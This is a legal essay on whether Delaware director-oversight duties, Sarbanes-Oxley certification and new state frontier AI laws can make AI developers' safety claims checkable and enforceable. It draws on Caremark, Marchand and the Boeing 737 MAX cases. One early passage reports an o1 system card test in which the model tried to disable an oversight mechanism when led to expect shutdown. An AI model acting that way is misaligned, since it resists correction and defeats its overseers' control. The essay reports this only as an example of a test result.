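# Director oversight duties and internal-control certification as checks on AI developers' safety claims

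## AI developers' safety claims and the law that applies to them

Companies that build the most capable AI models regularly make safety claims, which are public statements about a model's risks, the tests run on it or the safety practices the company follows. Most of these claims appear in either a safety framework or a system card. A safety framework sets out how a developer assesses severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches given levels of capability. A system card describes a new model and its test results. Outsiders mostly have to take both documents on trust, because the developer holds the models, the test logs and the internal correspondence.

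US corporate law has long dealt with a similar problem, since shareholders also rely on statements from managers who know far more than they do. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, Delaware courts have held directors to a duty to oversee the central risks of their company's business. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires executives of public companies to certify the company's accounts and the controls behind them, and requires outside auditors to examine those controls at larger companies. Neither tool was designed for AI, and whether they could let an outsider check an AI company's safety claims, and act on a false one, depends on the kind of claim, the company's structure and the laws that already bind it.

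### Four kinds of safety claim

Safety claims differ in what a developer commits itself to by making them. Four kinds cover most of what developers publish:

- A promise about future conduct. On May 27, 2026 OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework, a voluntary set of governance arrangements that it designed to match the AI laws of three states. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), notes that the release came on the day the Illinois House passed its bill.
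- A report of a test result. In its system card for the o1 model, published in December 2024, OpenAI reported on a test by the evaluation group Apollo Research. When the scenario led o1 to believe that it would face shutdown for pursuing its goal, the model tried to deactivate an oversight mechanism 5% of the time.
- A statement that the company followed its framework. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and reported some lapses, among them a set of evaluations that it finished three days late.
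- A judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable. In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model would, acting on its own, contribute to a later catastrophe. It called that risk "very low, but not completely negligible".

Test reports and statements about following a framework describe the past, so they are true or false when the company makes them. The 5% figure, for example, is false if the runs did not produce it. A true figure can still mislead, such as when the company left out a worse one. A promise implies that the company means to keep it, and that implied statement can be false from the start. The promise itself does not become false because the company breaks it a year later.

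Judgments about acceptable risk are harder to classify. "Very low" has no agreed number, and two careful people could read the same evidence and disagree. But such a judgment usually implies that the people who signed it believe it, and that the evidence they rely on exists and is as they describe it. Those implied claims can be false when the company publishes them, even if nobody can ever prove the conclusion wrong. One document often mixes judgments with factual claims. Anthropic's 2024 review also concluded that the lapses had posed minimal risk, which is a judgment, whereas a person with the calendar and the logs could confirm "three days late."

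### Verifiable claims and actionable claims

A claim is verifiable if someone outside the company's management can test it against stated criteria and has access to the evidence. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The criterion was clear, but the promise was not verifiable because the records of who used which machines stayed inside the company and no outsider had a right to see them.

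More often, the criterion is missing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria for managing risk. Scores ran from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Most developers wrote that they "may consider" actions as serious as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate", and they often left unclear who makes the final decision. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, because thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Seven scored zero on internal audit. The study concludes that vague commitments make it hard to determine whether a company has kept them.

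The percentages deserve some caution because the researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and graded against a model of risk management that SaferAI staff helped to write. That model uses nuclear power and aviation as its reference points, so young industries will score badly on it. The choice of model doesn't fully explain the low scores, though, since a company that copied the best practice of its peers on each criterion would have scored 54%. The finding about wording, which matters most for verification, rests on phrases that anyone can look up in the frameworks.

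A claim is actionable if its falsity or breach gives some person or authority a legal case with a remedy. Here four things have to be in place:

- a legal duty that covers the claim,
- a person or authority with the right to sue,
- a fault that the plaintiff can prove, which may mean showing what the speaker knew,
- a remedy that a court can order, such as damages, a penalty or an injunction.

The promise of computing power probably did not create a contract, since a company does not enter into a contract with the public just by announcing a plan on its website.

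Whether a safety claim can be tested and whether it can be legally enforced are separate questions. A developer might publish a benchmark score that any researcher could quickly refute, and it could still be unclear who has been wronged in a way that a court recognises. A statute can also make a developer's safety framework legally binding when the framework is worded so loosely that the authorities could prove almost no breach of it. Much of the difficulty with AI safety claims comes from commitments that are binding but vague.

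### Directors, shareholders and the SEC

Shareholders elect a corporation's board of directors, and the board appoints and supervises the executives. Directors owe the company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves and deliberate properly before they decide. Under the business judgment rule, however, judges generally won't second-guess an informed decision by directors who had no personal stake in it, even if it turned out badly.

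Directors also owe a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the company rather than for themselves. A director who consciously disregards a known duty acts in bad faith and so breaches the duty of loyalty, even without self-dealing. Bad faith requires more than carelessness or poor judgment. Delaware courts treat the duty of oversight as part of the duty of loyalty, so a plaintiff who shows only that a board was careless about safety will lose.

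Directors owe these duties to the company and its shareholders, not to its users or the public. A person injured by an AI model may well have a claim against the company, but not one against its directors for breach of these duties.

The usual way to enforce directors' duties is the derivative suit. If directors harm the company, the legal claim belongs to the company, and the board ordinarily decides whether to bring it. Because boards are reluctant to sue their own members, the law lets a shareholder sue on the company's behalf under certain conditions. Any recovery goes to the company, not the shareholder. Damages depend on what the company lost, so a false safety claim that brought in customers and was never exposed might leave nothing to recover, whatever danger it concealed.

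Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a form in which directors must balance several interests instead of putting shareholders first. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, lists them: the financial interests of stockholders, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains in the long run. That sounds like a promise of safety with legal force behind it, but Delaware's statute gives the people affected no right to sue over how directors strike the balance. The form gives directors more to consider without giving outsiders a way to hold them to it. (Anthropic's unusual share classes and its trust, which affect who controls the board, are a separate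 matter.)

How much a company must disclose depends largely on whether it reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates US securities markets. A private company sells shares to founders, staff and selected investors, and can keep its accounts mostly private. Once it sells shares to the public in a registered offering, lists them on an exchange or passes certain limits on size and number of shareholders, it becomes a reporting company and must file annual and quarterly reports and promptly disclose certain major events. Sarbanes-Oxley certification applies to the annual and quarterly reports, so an AI developer that does not file them is not subject to it. The federal ban on securities fraud, however, also covers private companies.

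The main US developers stood as follows in December 2026.

| Developer | Legal form | State of incorporation | Listing status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Delaware | Nasdaq, since November 19, 2026 |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation | Delaware | Private |
| Google DeepMind | Unit of Alphabet, an ordinary business corporation | Delaware (Alphabet) | Alphabet trades on Nasdaq |
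| Meta | Ordinary business corporation | Delaware | Nasdaq |
| SpaceXAI | AI business of SpaceX, an ordinary business corporation | Texas (SpaceX) | SpaceX trades on Nasdaq, since June 12, 2026 |

Alphabet's and Meta's states of incorporation are taken from their annual reports for 2025. SpaceX and Anthropic went public very recently. SpaceX had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI shortly before its listing (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*). *SpaceX opens 11% higher at $150 a share* (Associated Press, 2026) reports its first day of trading, and *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (Euronews, 2026) reports Anthropic's, five months later.

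OpenAI has also submitted draft IPO paperwork to the SEC in confidence, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (June 2026). A confidential draft does not make OpenAI a reporting company. In an interview, its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026 (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). By December 1, the company expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

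US courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes about directors' duties, wherever the company operates. Delaware's duty of oversight therefore governs the boards of four of the five companies. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a Texas corporation, so a SpaceX shareholder would have to rely on Texas law.

### The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois

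Until 2026, US developers' safety frameworks were generally voluntary. California changed this with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York and Illinois have since passed laws that follow the same template.

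All three states put their main duties on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The California act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts operations used in later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, and it includes affiliates' revenue. New York uses the same rules.

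The California act's main requirement is that a large developer "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, mitigations, the use of outside assessors, security for the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves) and risks from the developer's internal use of its models.

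The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, repeats the duty almost word for word but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the Illinois version as a duty to create, implement, publish and annually update a framework.

As of December 2026, only California's duty is in force. New York's begins on January 1, 2027, according to the codified text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026). The Illinois act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, also takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), however, its framework duty does not start until January 1, 2028, along with an annual outside audit that the other two states do not require.

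Under these laws, a developer that fails to comply with its own framework commits a violation, and the California and New York texts do not require the state to prove intent. All three acts also prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, subject to a good-faith exception. But only the state can enforce the framework duty. In California the Attorney General alone may sue for the penalty, and neither New York nor Illinois gives private parties a right of action. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California; in New York and Illinois it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so the fine alone seems unlikely to deter a company of that size, though an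 official finding that it broke its own safety rules might harm it more.

The laws do much less to make frameworks verifiable. Legislators chose the topics frameworks must cover and left the content to the developers, so the state can punish a company that omits a topic or breaks its own rule, but it has little power over one whose rules are weak. A developer that has written that it "may consider" a pause can decline to pause without breaching anything. It can also amend the framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues observe that what counts as a violation of a company's own framework remains legally unclear. This gives developers a reason to keep their commitments vague, because more specific commitments bring greater legal exposure.

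The California and New York acts leave company law unchanged, since both provide that the new duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies. California also requires large developers to give employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers and violations of the act. The developer must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in a report. A director who has received such a report cannot easily argue later that the board was unaware of the problem.

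## How the duty of oversight works, from Caremark to the 737 MAX

Delaware law did not always expect directors to look for warning signs. In 1963, the state's Supreme Court held in *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* that directors with no cause for suspicion did not have to set up a system for detecting wrongdoing by employees, which gave boards little legal reason to find out more. Allis-Chalmers had broken antitrust law, but its directors had not known, and the court found no breach of duty.

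### Caremark and the duty to have a reporting system

The present duty of oversight dates from *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996). William Allen was then the chief judge of the Court of Chancery, the Delaware court that hears most disputes about directors' duties. Caremark was a health care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. Federal law prohibited it from paying doctors to refer Medicare or Medicaid patients, but it had consulting and research contracts with doctors who prescribed its products. Prosecutors treated some of these contracts as disguised kickbacks. Caremark pleaded guilty to one count of mail fraud and paid about $250 million in all, and shareholders sued the directors to recover that loss.

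The evidence against the directors was thin. Lawyers had advised them that the contracts were lawful, though open to challenge. In February 1993 a board committee reviewed a report by Price Waterhouse, the company's outside auditor, that found no material weakness in Caremark's controls. According to the later indictment, improper payments to one doctor continued throughout that year.

The two sides agreed to settle, so Allen had to decide only whether the terms were fair. That depended on how strong the shareholders' case was, which in turn depended on what the law required of directors. He read the 1963 case narrowly because the Delaware Supreme Court had since taken the board's role more seriously, directors cannot supervise a company without timely information, and new federal sentencing rules rewarded companies that had compliance programs. He concluded that directors must try in good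 faith to make sure the company has a reporting system that they judge adequate to bring them the information they need.

This duty leaves the system's level of detail to the board's business judgment, and Allen accepted that even a well-designed system will sometimes miss violations. Directors who did not know of the wrongdoing are liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt at all to set up a reporting system. Allen called the shareholders' theory possibly the hardest in corporate law to win on. He defended the high bar by arguing that qualified people would otherwise refuse to serve on boards. A board that honestly adopts a mediocre reporting system has therefore done its duty, so meeting the *Caremark* standard is weak evidence that the system was any good.

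Allen found the claims extremely weak and approved the settlement, in which Caremark promised a new compliance committee and regular reports to the board. The terms he described included no payment from the directors.

### Stone v. Ritter and the charter shield

Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter*. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees had failed to report suspicious transactions. Shareholders sued the directors but conceded that no red flags had reached them, and the shareholders lost.

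Under *Stone*, directors breach the duty if they fail to set up any reporting system, or if they have one but consciously ignore it, so that they never learn of problems or never act on them. Lawyers call these "prong one" and "prong two" of *Caremark*, but "no-system claim" and "red-flag claim" are easier to keep apart. In either case, the plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were failing in their duty. Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable* (2006) stresses that, where there were no red flags, judges look at what the directors did to set up a system and do not infer bad faith from a bad outcome.

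*Stone* also moved oversight from the duty of care, where Allen had placed it, to the duty of loyalty, as the law firm Gibson Dunn (2006) explained. The change has large practical effects because a 1986 Delaware statute allows a company's charter, its founding document, to protect directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Most large companies have adopted such a provision. Caremark had one, and its directors had raised it as a defence. If oversight had remained a matter of care alone, directors at most large companies could have defeated a claim for damages by citing the charter.

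But shareholders have to prove more. In a later case about Citigroup, a Delaware judge explained that directors who respond to warnings with reckless indifference may well breach the duty of care, but the charter shield then protects them. Suppose a board receives an alarming report, spends ten minutes on it and accepts a weak explanation. Its members may have been grossly negligent and still owe no damages, unless a shareholder can show that they knew they were neglecting their duty.

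Shareholders also have to meet this standard very early in a case. Because the claim belongs to the company, a shareholder who has not first asked the board to sue must show that asking would have been futile. Usually that means showing that at least half of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability, or depend on someone who does. The complaint must contain specific facts, which shareholders have to gather before they can demand evidence and question witnesses. Most of the decisions discussed below therefore concern whether a case could go ahead. In those decisions, the judges assumed that the shareholders' well-supported allegations were true, and no trial had established that any director acted in bad faith.

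### Marchand v. Barnhill: listeria at Blue Bell

For years after *Stone*, oversight claims seldom survived a motion to dismiss. Expectations changed with the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company that made only ice cream. In 2015 federal health officials linked its products to ten listeria infections, three of them fatal, according to Fortune (2015). Blue Bell stopped production that April and recalled everything it sold, in 23 states. According to the opinion, the company laid off more than a third of its workforce. It then ran short of cash and had to accept a private-equity investment that diluted the existing shareholders.

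One of those shareholders, Jack Marchand, used his right to inspect company records before he sued (the law firm Hunton). The inspection let him compare what managers had known with what the board had discussed. Regulators had found problems at Blue Bell's plants between 2009 and 2013 (Goodwin, 2019). Management received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak (VanHofwegen, in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a summary for law students), but the board's minutes for that year mentioned none of them.

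According to the complaint, the board had almost no means of hearing about contamination. It had no food safety committee, no set time in the year for considering the subject, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers passed on some favourable information about food safety but left out unfavourable reports.

The directors answered that Blue Bell had plenty of safety systems. They pointed to its sanitation manuals, outside testing and audits, compliance with federal and state food rules, and managers' briefings to the board on operations. The Court of Chancery accepted this. In its view, Marchand was complaining that the systems had worked badly, while *Caremark* liability requires that directors made no real attempt to put a system in place.

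The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The manuals, tests and inspections gave plant managers and regulators information about conditions on the production line, but provided no way for it to reach the directors. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the court held that nominal compliance with food regulations did not imply that the board had a monitoring system of its own. Such regulations are mostly not addressed to boards, so a company can pass monthly inspections for years while its directors hear nothing about safety.

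Under *Marchand*, the duty requires a board to "try" to put a reasonable system of monitoring and reporting in place at its own level. Boards keep wide discretion over how they design their systems, but a company that sells only food depends on that food being safe to eat, so the court called food safety "mission critical" and required the board to oversee it more rigorously than other risks. Before *Marchand*, directors could hope that a general compliance program would be enough. Since then, judges have asked whether the program covered the risk that could destroy the company. The court gave no formula for identifying such a risk, which was obvious in this case because the company had one product and three people had died.

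Marchand also won a separate point about independence, which a director can lack even without a financial stake in a dispute, by being too close to the people involved. He wanted to sue two executives, including Paul Kruse, the chief executive, whose family had long run Blue Bell. The lower court had found him one director short of showing that the board could not decide the matter impartially. The Supreme Court disagreed about W.J. Rankin, a retired executive on the board. Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill* summarises the reasons: Rankin owed his career of several decades to the Kruse family, and a local fundraising campaign had led to a building being named after him.

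### Clovis, Hughes and Chou

Three decisions over the next fourteen months applied the duty to other kinds of failure.

*In re Clovis Oncology* (October 2019) was a red-flag case about test results. Vice Chancellor Joseph Slights, whose dismissal of *Marchand* the Supreme Court had just overturned, let the shareholders' suit proceed. Clovis had no drug on the market, and its future depended on one for lung cancer. Its trial protocol counted a tumour as responding only if a later scan confirmed the response, but managers published a success rate that included unconfirmed responses. The complaint alleged that the directors received reports showing the discrepancy and did nothing. Slights held that when a company operates under mission-critical regulation, the board must monitor its oversight system as well as set it up. *Clovis* is the closest of these cases to a dispute over an AI developer's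 test results because it involved a published figure, a stated rule for calculating it and internal reports that allegedly showed the mismatch.

*Hughes v. Hu* (April 2020) concerned Kandi Technologies, a maker of vehicles and parts with a history of unreliable accounts. Its audit committee met rarely and briefly. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster let a no-system claim go forward, because a board does not make a good-faith effort at oversight merely by having an audit committee.

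*Teamsters Local 443 v. Chou* (August 2020) involved AmerisourceBergen, a large drug distributor with a subsidiary that had filled syringes with cancer drugs in unsterile conditions. The alleged red flags were a law firm's report on gaps in the company's compliance program, a former executive's whistleblower suit and a federal subpoena. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock allowed the claim to proceed even though the subsidiary was a minor part of the business, so a mission-critical risk does not have to come from a company's main product. *Chou* also helps plaintiffs when the records have gaps, because if a company has handed over its documents and nothing in them clears the directors, a judge may infer that no such evidence exists.

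### Boeing's board before the first crash

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn ruled on the resulting shareholder suit in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021). The plaintiffs, led by New York State's comptroller and a Colorado pension fund for firefighters and police, had obtained more than 44,100 internal documents before filing their complaint. The account below is based on the complaint and those documents, which Zurn had to read in the plaintiffs' favour.

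The board approved the 737 MAX in August 2011, under pressure from a fuel-efficient rival made by Airbus. Three people who attended the meeting recalled that no director asked whether fitting larger engines to an old design would affect safety. It did, because the engines' position made the plane's nose tend to tilt upwards. Boeing added software, known as MCAS, that pushed the nose back down.

MCAS relied on a single external sensor of a type known to fail. In its analysis, Boeing found that the result could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to recognise and respond to the software, but it rated the danger as remote because it assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. The pilots' manuals did not properly describe MCAS.

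None of this reached the board, which had few ways of hearing about it. None of the board's five standing committees was responsible for aircraft safety, and none of their charters mentioned it. The audit committee handled risk in general, but it concentrated on finance and production and never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX. By contrast, Southwest, Delta, United and three other airlines had board-level safety oversight. A former director who left in 2011 had said that the board had no tools for overseeing safety.

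Managers' regular reports to directors covered sales, deliveries and competitors. Boeing had an internal body that reviewed safety complaints, but it ranked below the most senior executives and had no link to the board. In the summer of 2018, an engineer who managed work at the 737 factory wrote to the head of the program that he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing plane. Some such complaints reached senior management, but the directors saw none of them.

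### The response to the first crash

On October 29, 2018, MCAS repeatedly forced down the nose of Lion Air Flight 610 before it crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aircraft safety, estimated that without a fix the existing fleet would suffer a fatal crash every two to three years, and Boeing reached the same conclusion in its own assessment.

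Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, first emailed the directors about the crash on November 5. He told them the fleet was safe and did not mention MCAS. A week later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had withheld information about the system from pilots and airlines. One director forwarded a news summary to Muilenburg and asked him to brief the board. Muilenburg told the board that the article was false and blamed the Lion Air crew.

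The board first convened on November 23, in an optional telephone call with no minutes. At its regular two-day meeting in December, it set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February 2019 the directors considered an investigation of their own but decided to postpone it until regulators had finished theirs or the board thought one appropriate. Less than two weeks later, on March 10, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after MCAS again activated repeatedly, killing 157 people.

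Muilenburg lobbied the administration to keep the plane flying. He told the directors on March 12 that other countries were grounding it because of public and political pressure rather than new facts. The FAA grounded it the next day, and the board did not consider grounding it until after that. The board's first thorough discussion of MCAS, the certification process and pilot training came at the end of April and lasted about two and a quarter hours. Later that year it created a permanent safety committee and a channel for employees' safety complaints to reach directors.

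While the board was making these changes, David Calhoun, its lead director, gave a series of newspaper interviews. Boeing's stated aim for them was to present the board as an independent body that had exercised proper oversight. Zurn compared what he told reporters with the pleaded facts and the board's records:

| What Calhoun said publicly | What the complaint and records showed |
|---|---|
| Boeing notified the board immediately after the Lion Air crash | Muilenburg's first email came a week later |
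| The board met very quickly | It held an optional call 25 days after the crash and a formal meeting in mid-December |
| The board helped to evaluate the plane's safety risks | It first examined MCAS critically in April 2019 |
| The board considered grounding the plane after the Lion Air crash | No minutes or agendas from November 2018 to March 2019 mention this |
| After the Ethiopian crash, the board met within 24 hours and recommended grounding | The board's call on grounding took place three days later, after the FAA had acted over Boeing's objection |

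These safety claims about the company's own practices were specific enough to check. Shareholders could check them because Delaware law gave them access to board papers and executives' emails, which an outsider reading the interviews in 2019 did not have.

### The 2021 ruling

Zurn let both the no-system claim and the red-flag claim against the directors proceed. Aircraft safety was as central to Boeing as food safety was to Blue Bell, and the two boards had failed in very similar ways. Boeing's directors pointed out that they had tracked the FAA's certification of the plane, toured Boeing's factories and seen presentations that listed safety among the company's values. Zurn found that they had tracked certification mainly to learn when Boeing could start selling the plane. As in *Marchand*, a regulator's approval of the product did not replace the board's own monitoring. Reports whose timing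 and content were left to managers did not amount to an oversight system.

The directors answered the red-flag claim by arguing that Boeing had extensive reporting systems. Zurn replied that even if it did, they ignored the Lion Air crash. The directors needed no internal system to learn of a crash that was so widely reported. She treated their February decision to delay an investigation as part of a conscious choice to accept management's word, despite press reports that gave them good reason to doubt it.

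The harder question was whether the directors knew they were failing. Zurn inferred this partly from the missing structures, as the Supreme Court had done in *Marchand*, but she also relied on the directors' own words. After the second crash one of them, Arthur Collins, wrote to Calhoun that the board should devote a whole meeting to quality. He recalled that at Medtronic, a medical device company where both men had been directors, board meetings had opened with a review of product safety. Zurn concluded that the directors understood what they should have been doing. She drew a similar conclusion from the interviews, reasoning that Calhoun, at least, would not have invented these acts of oversight unless he knew the board was supposed to perform them.

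These inferences were enough to let the case proceed, but a trial might have weakened them. Collins wrote after both crashes, when the need for a safety review was obvious, and in the same email he said that he did not think Boeing had a systemic quality problem. Calhoun's statements are evidence of what Calhoun knew, and say less about his colleagues. Calhoun's false statements also gave the shareholders no separate claim in this ruling; their importance was as evidence of bad faith. (The SEC penalised Boeing in 2022 over other public statements about the plane.)

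Other parts of the suit failed. The board had allowed Muilenburg to retire with unvested stock awards worth about $38.6 million, and Zurn held that directors could reasonably have wanted to avoid a public fight with him. She also dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unable to decide whether to sue them. As a result, executives who had known of the defects but did not sit on the board were no longer defendants.

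### The $237.5 million settlement

The directors settled in November 2021, two months after the ruling, without admitting wrongdoing. Boeing received $237.5 million, all of it from the directors' liability insurers, so the directors paid nothing themselves. Delaware law generally doesn't let a company reimburse directors for what they pay to settle a derivative suit, but it does let the company buy insurance that covers those payments. Boeing had estimated in 2020 that the crashes and the grounding had cost it more than $22.5 billion, so the settlement recovered about 1% of the loss.

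Boeing also agreed to changes in how it is run:

- It would add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or the oversight of product safety.
- It would keep the roles of chair and chief executive separate.
- It would set up an ombudsperson program through which employees could raise safety concerns.
- It would publish a report on safety every year.

Of these terms, only the annual report gives the public new information, and Boeing writes it. The other changes might well help directors hear bad news sooner, but they don't let outsiders test what the company says about its planes.

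### What the successful cases had in common

*Marchand* and *Boeing* are the clearest cases in which shareholders' claims over product safety survived a motion to dismiss, and their facts are unusually alike. Each company had one overriding safety risk, so neither board could plausibly say it had been concentrating on a more serious one. In both cases people had died, which made the failure public and cost the company a great deal of money, so shareholders had a large loss to sue over.

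Each company also had an established safety regulator, either the Food and Drug Administration or the FAA. Following the rules was no defence for the directors, but the regulators' standards, inspections and enforcement records helped the plaintiffs by giving them dated warnings to compare with the dates of board meetings. Without such records, it is much harder to show that managers knew of a danger at a particular time and kept it from the directors.

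The other three cases suggest that a plaintiff can do without some of these features. *Clovis* involved misleading trial results and *Hughes* involved unreliable accounts, and neither claim depended on a death. In *Chou*, the danger came from a small subsidiary. In every case, shareholders needed records showing either that the board barely discussed the subject or that directors ignored warnings that reached them. At Blue Bell and Boeing, the strongest evidence was the lack of discussion in the minutes. Shareholders could prove this only because they had inspected the companies' records before suing, a right that Delaware has since narrowed.

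## Limits of the duty of oversight

Shareholders usually lose oversight cases even after reading the company's board papers. In *A New Caremark Era* (2021), law professor Roy Shapira explained that *Marchand* ended a period in which judges dismissed such suits almost routinely. Plaintiffs still have to show bad faith, however.

### What a complaint has to show

Delaware judges presume that directors acted in good faith, and a shareholder has to rebut that presumption with specific facts about each director. Considering Boeing's board for a second time in *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, Zurn (2026) gathered the earlier rulings on what those facts must show. As in *Stone*, they must show that the directors knew they were failing in their duties. A failed remedy does not show this, so if a board hears of a fault and approves a remedy that turns out to be too weak or too late, a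 judge will generally treat this as an honest mistake.

Directors rarely write down that they are ignoring a problem, so plaintiffs have to infer it from what the board read and did next. Almost any response by the board makes that inference harder.

### Business risk and breaches of law

Judges also ask what kind of risk the directors neglected. The clearest example is *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), the derivative case over the SolarWinds hack. SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. Hackers working for Russian intelligence planted malicious code in its updates, which went out to as many as 18,000 customers before the attack came to light in December 2020. The shareholders alleged that the board had left cybersecurity to two committees and that the full board had not discussed it in the two years before the attack.

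Vice Chancellor Glasscock, who had let the *Chou* case proceed, dismissed this one. The shareholders had not identified a law that SolarWinds itself had broken, since the crime was the hackers'. Where no statute or regulation settles the matter, he reasoned, deciding how much effort to spend on keeping criminals out means evaluating business risk, "the quintessential board function". He could imagine an extreme case in which bad faith about a business risk would make directors liable, but no Delaware court had ever imposed liability on that basis alone. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed his ruling in 2023. (The SEC brought a case of its own over what SolarWinds had told investors about its security.)

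Courts draw this distinction because judges don't trust themselves to say, after a disaster, how much risk a company should have run, whereas a statute gives them a fixed line to apply. In a 2023 ruling that Zurn quotes, another Delaware judge wrote, "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." The court relied on the same reasoning in *Marchner v. B. Riley Financial* in 2026. According to *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims* (Sultanian, 2026), it held that directors' oversight duties concern the company's own compliance and do not extend to detecting other people's misconduct, even when the company has a lot of money at stake.

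It is somewhat unclear how strict this limit is. In a 2024 case about the credit bureau TransUnion, the judge wrote that the risks directors ignored must be legal violations "so obvious and material that disregarding them amounts to bad faith". Other rulings also count a warning that the company was heading for another kind of serious harm. Zurn cites both versions without choosing between them. A plaintiff whose case involves great danger but no illegality can therefore argue that the directors are liable, but that argument has not led to liability in any Delaware precedent.

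### Profitable lawbreaking

Directors may weigh risks, but they may not knowingly have the company break the law, even if the profit would exceed the fine. The standard example is Massey Energy, a coal company whose Upper Big Branch mine exploded in 2010, killing 29 miners. The plaintiffs alleged that the chief executive dominated the board, knowingly flouted mine safety laws and put miners at risk to cut costs. In 2011 a Delaware judge found it conceivable, if those allegations were true, that the company's leaders had acted in bad faith. He wrote that nobody can be loyal to a Delaware corporation while knowingly causing it to seek profit by violating the law.

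Even that claim never reached trial. Another company acquired Massey in 2011, which generally ends shareholders' right to sue on the old company's behalf, and the court dismissed the case in 2017, according to a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

*Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, by Yim, Cohen and Weiden, describes a ruling in *Brewer v. Turner* (2025) by Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, chief judge of the Court of Chancery. The directors of Regions Bank did not ignore warnings about an unlawful practice, but they took a year and a half to end it. The complaint suggested that they were using the time to plan how to replace the revenue. McCormick let the case go ahead. She also accepted a former executive's whistleblower complaint as a red flag, and held that several weaker warnings could add up to one.

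### The door-plug blowout

On January 5, 2024, a door plug flew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 at 15,000 feet as the plane climbed out of Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an unused exit. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents, found that four bolts were missing. The fuselage had arrived from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, with defective rivets. To fix them, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, removed the bolts and opened the plug, although nobody on the job that day had experience with door plugs. After replacing the rivets, they closed the plug without putting the bolts back, recording that they had removed them or carrying out a quality inspection.

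The FAA grounded 171 planes and in effect capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month. Its audit listed 97 alleged instances of noncompliance. The Justice Department concluded that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement that had let it avoid prosecution over the two crashes.

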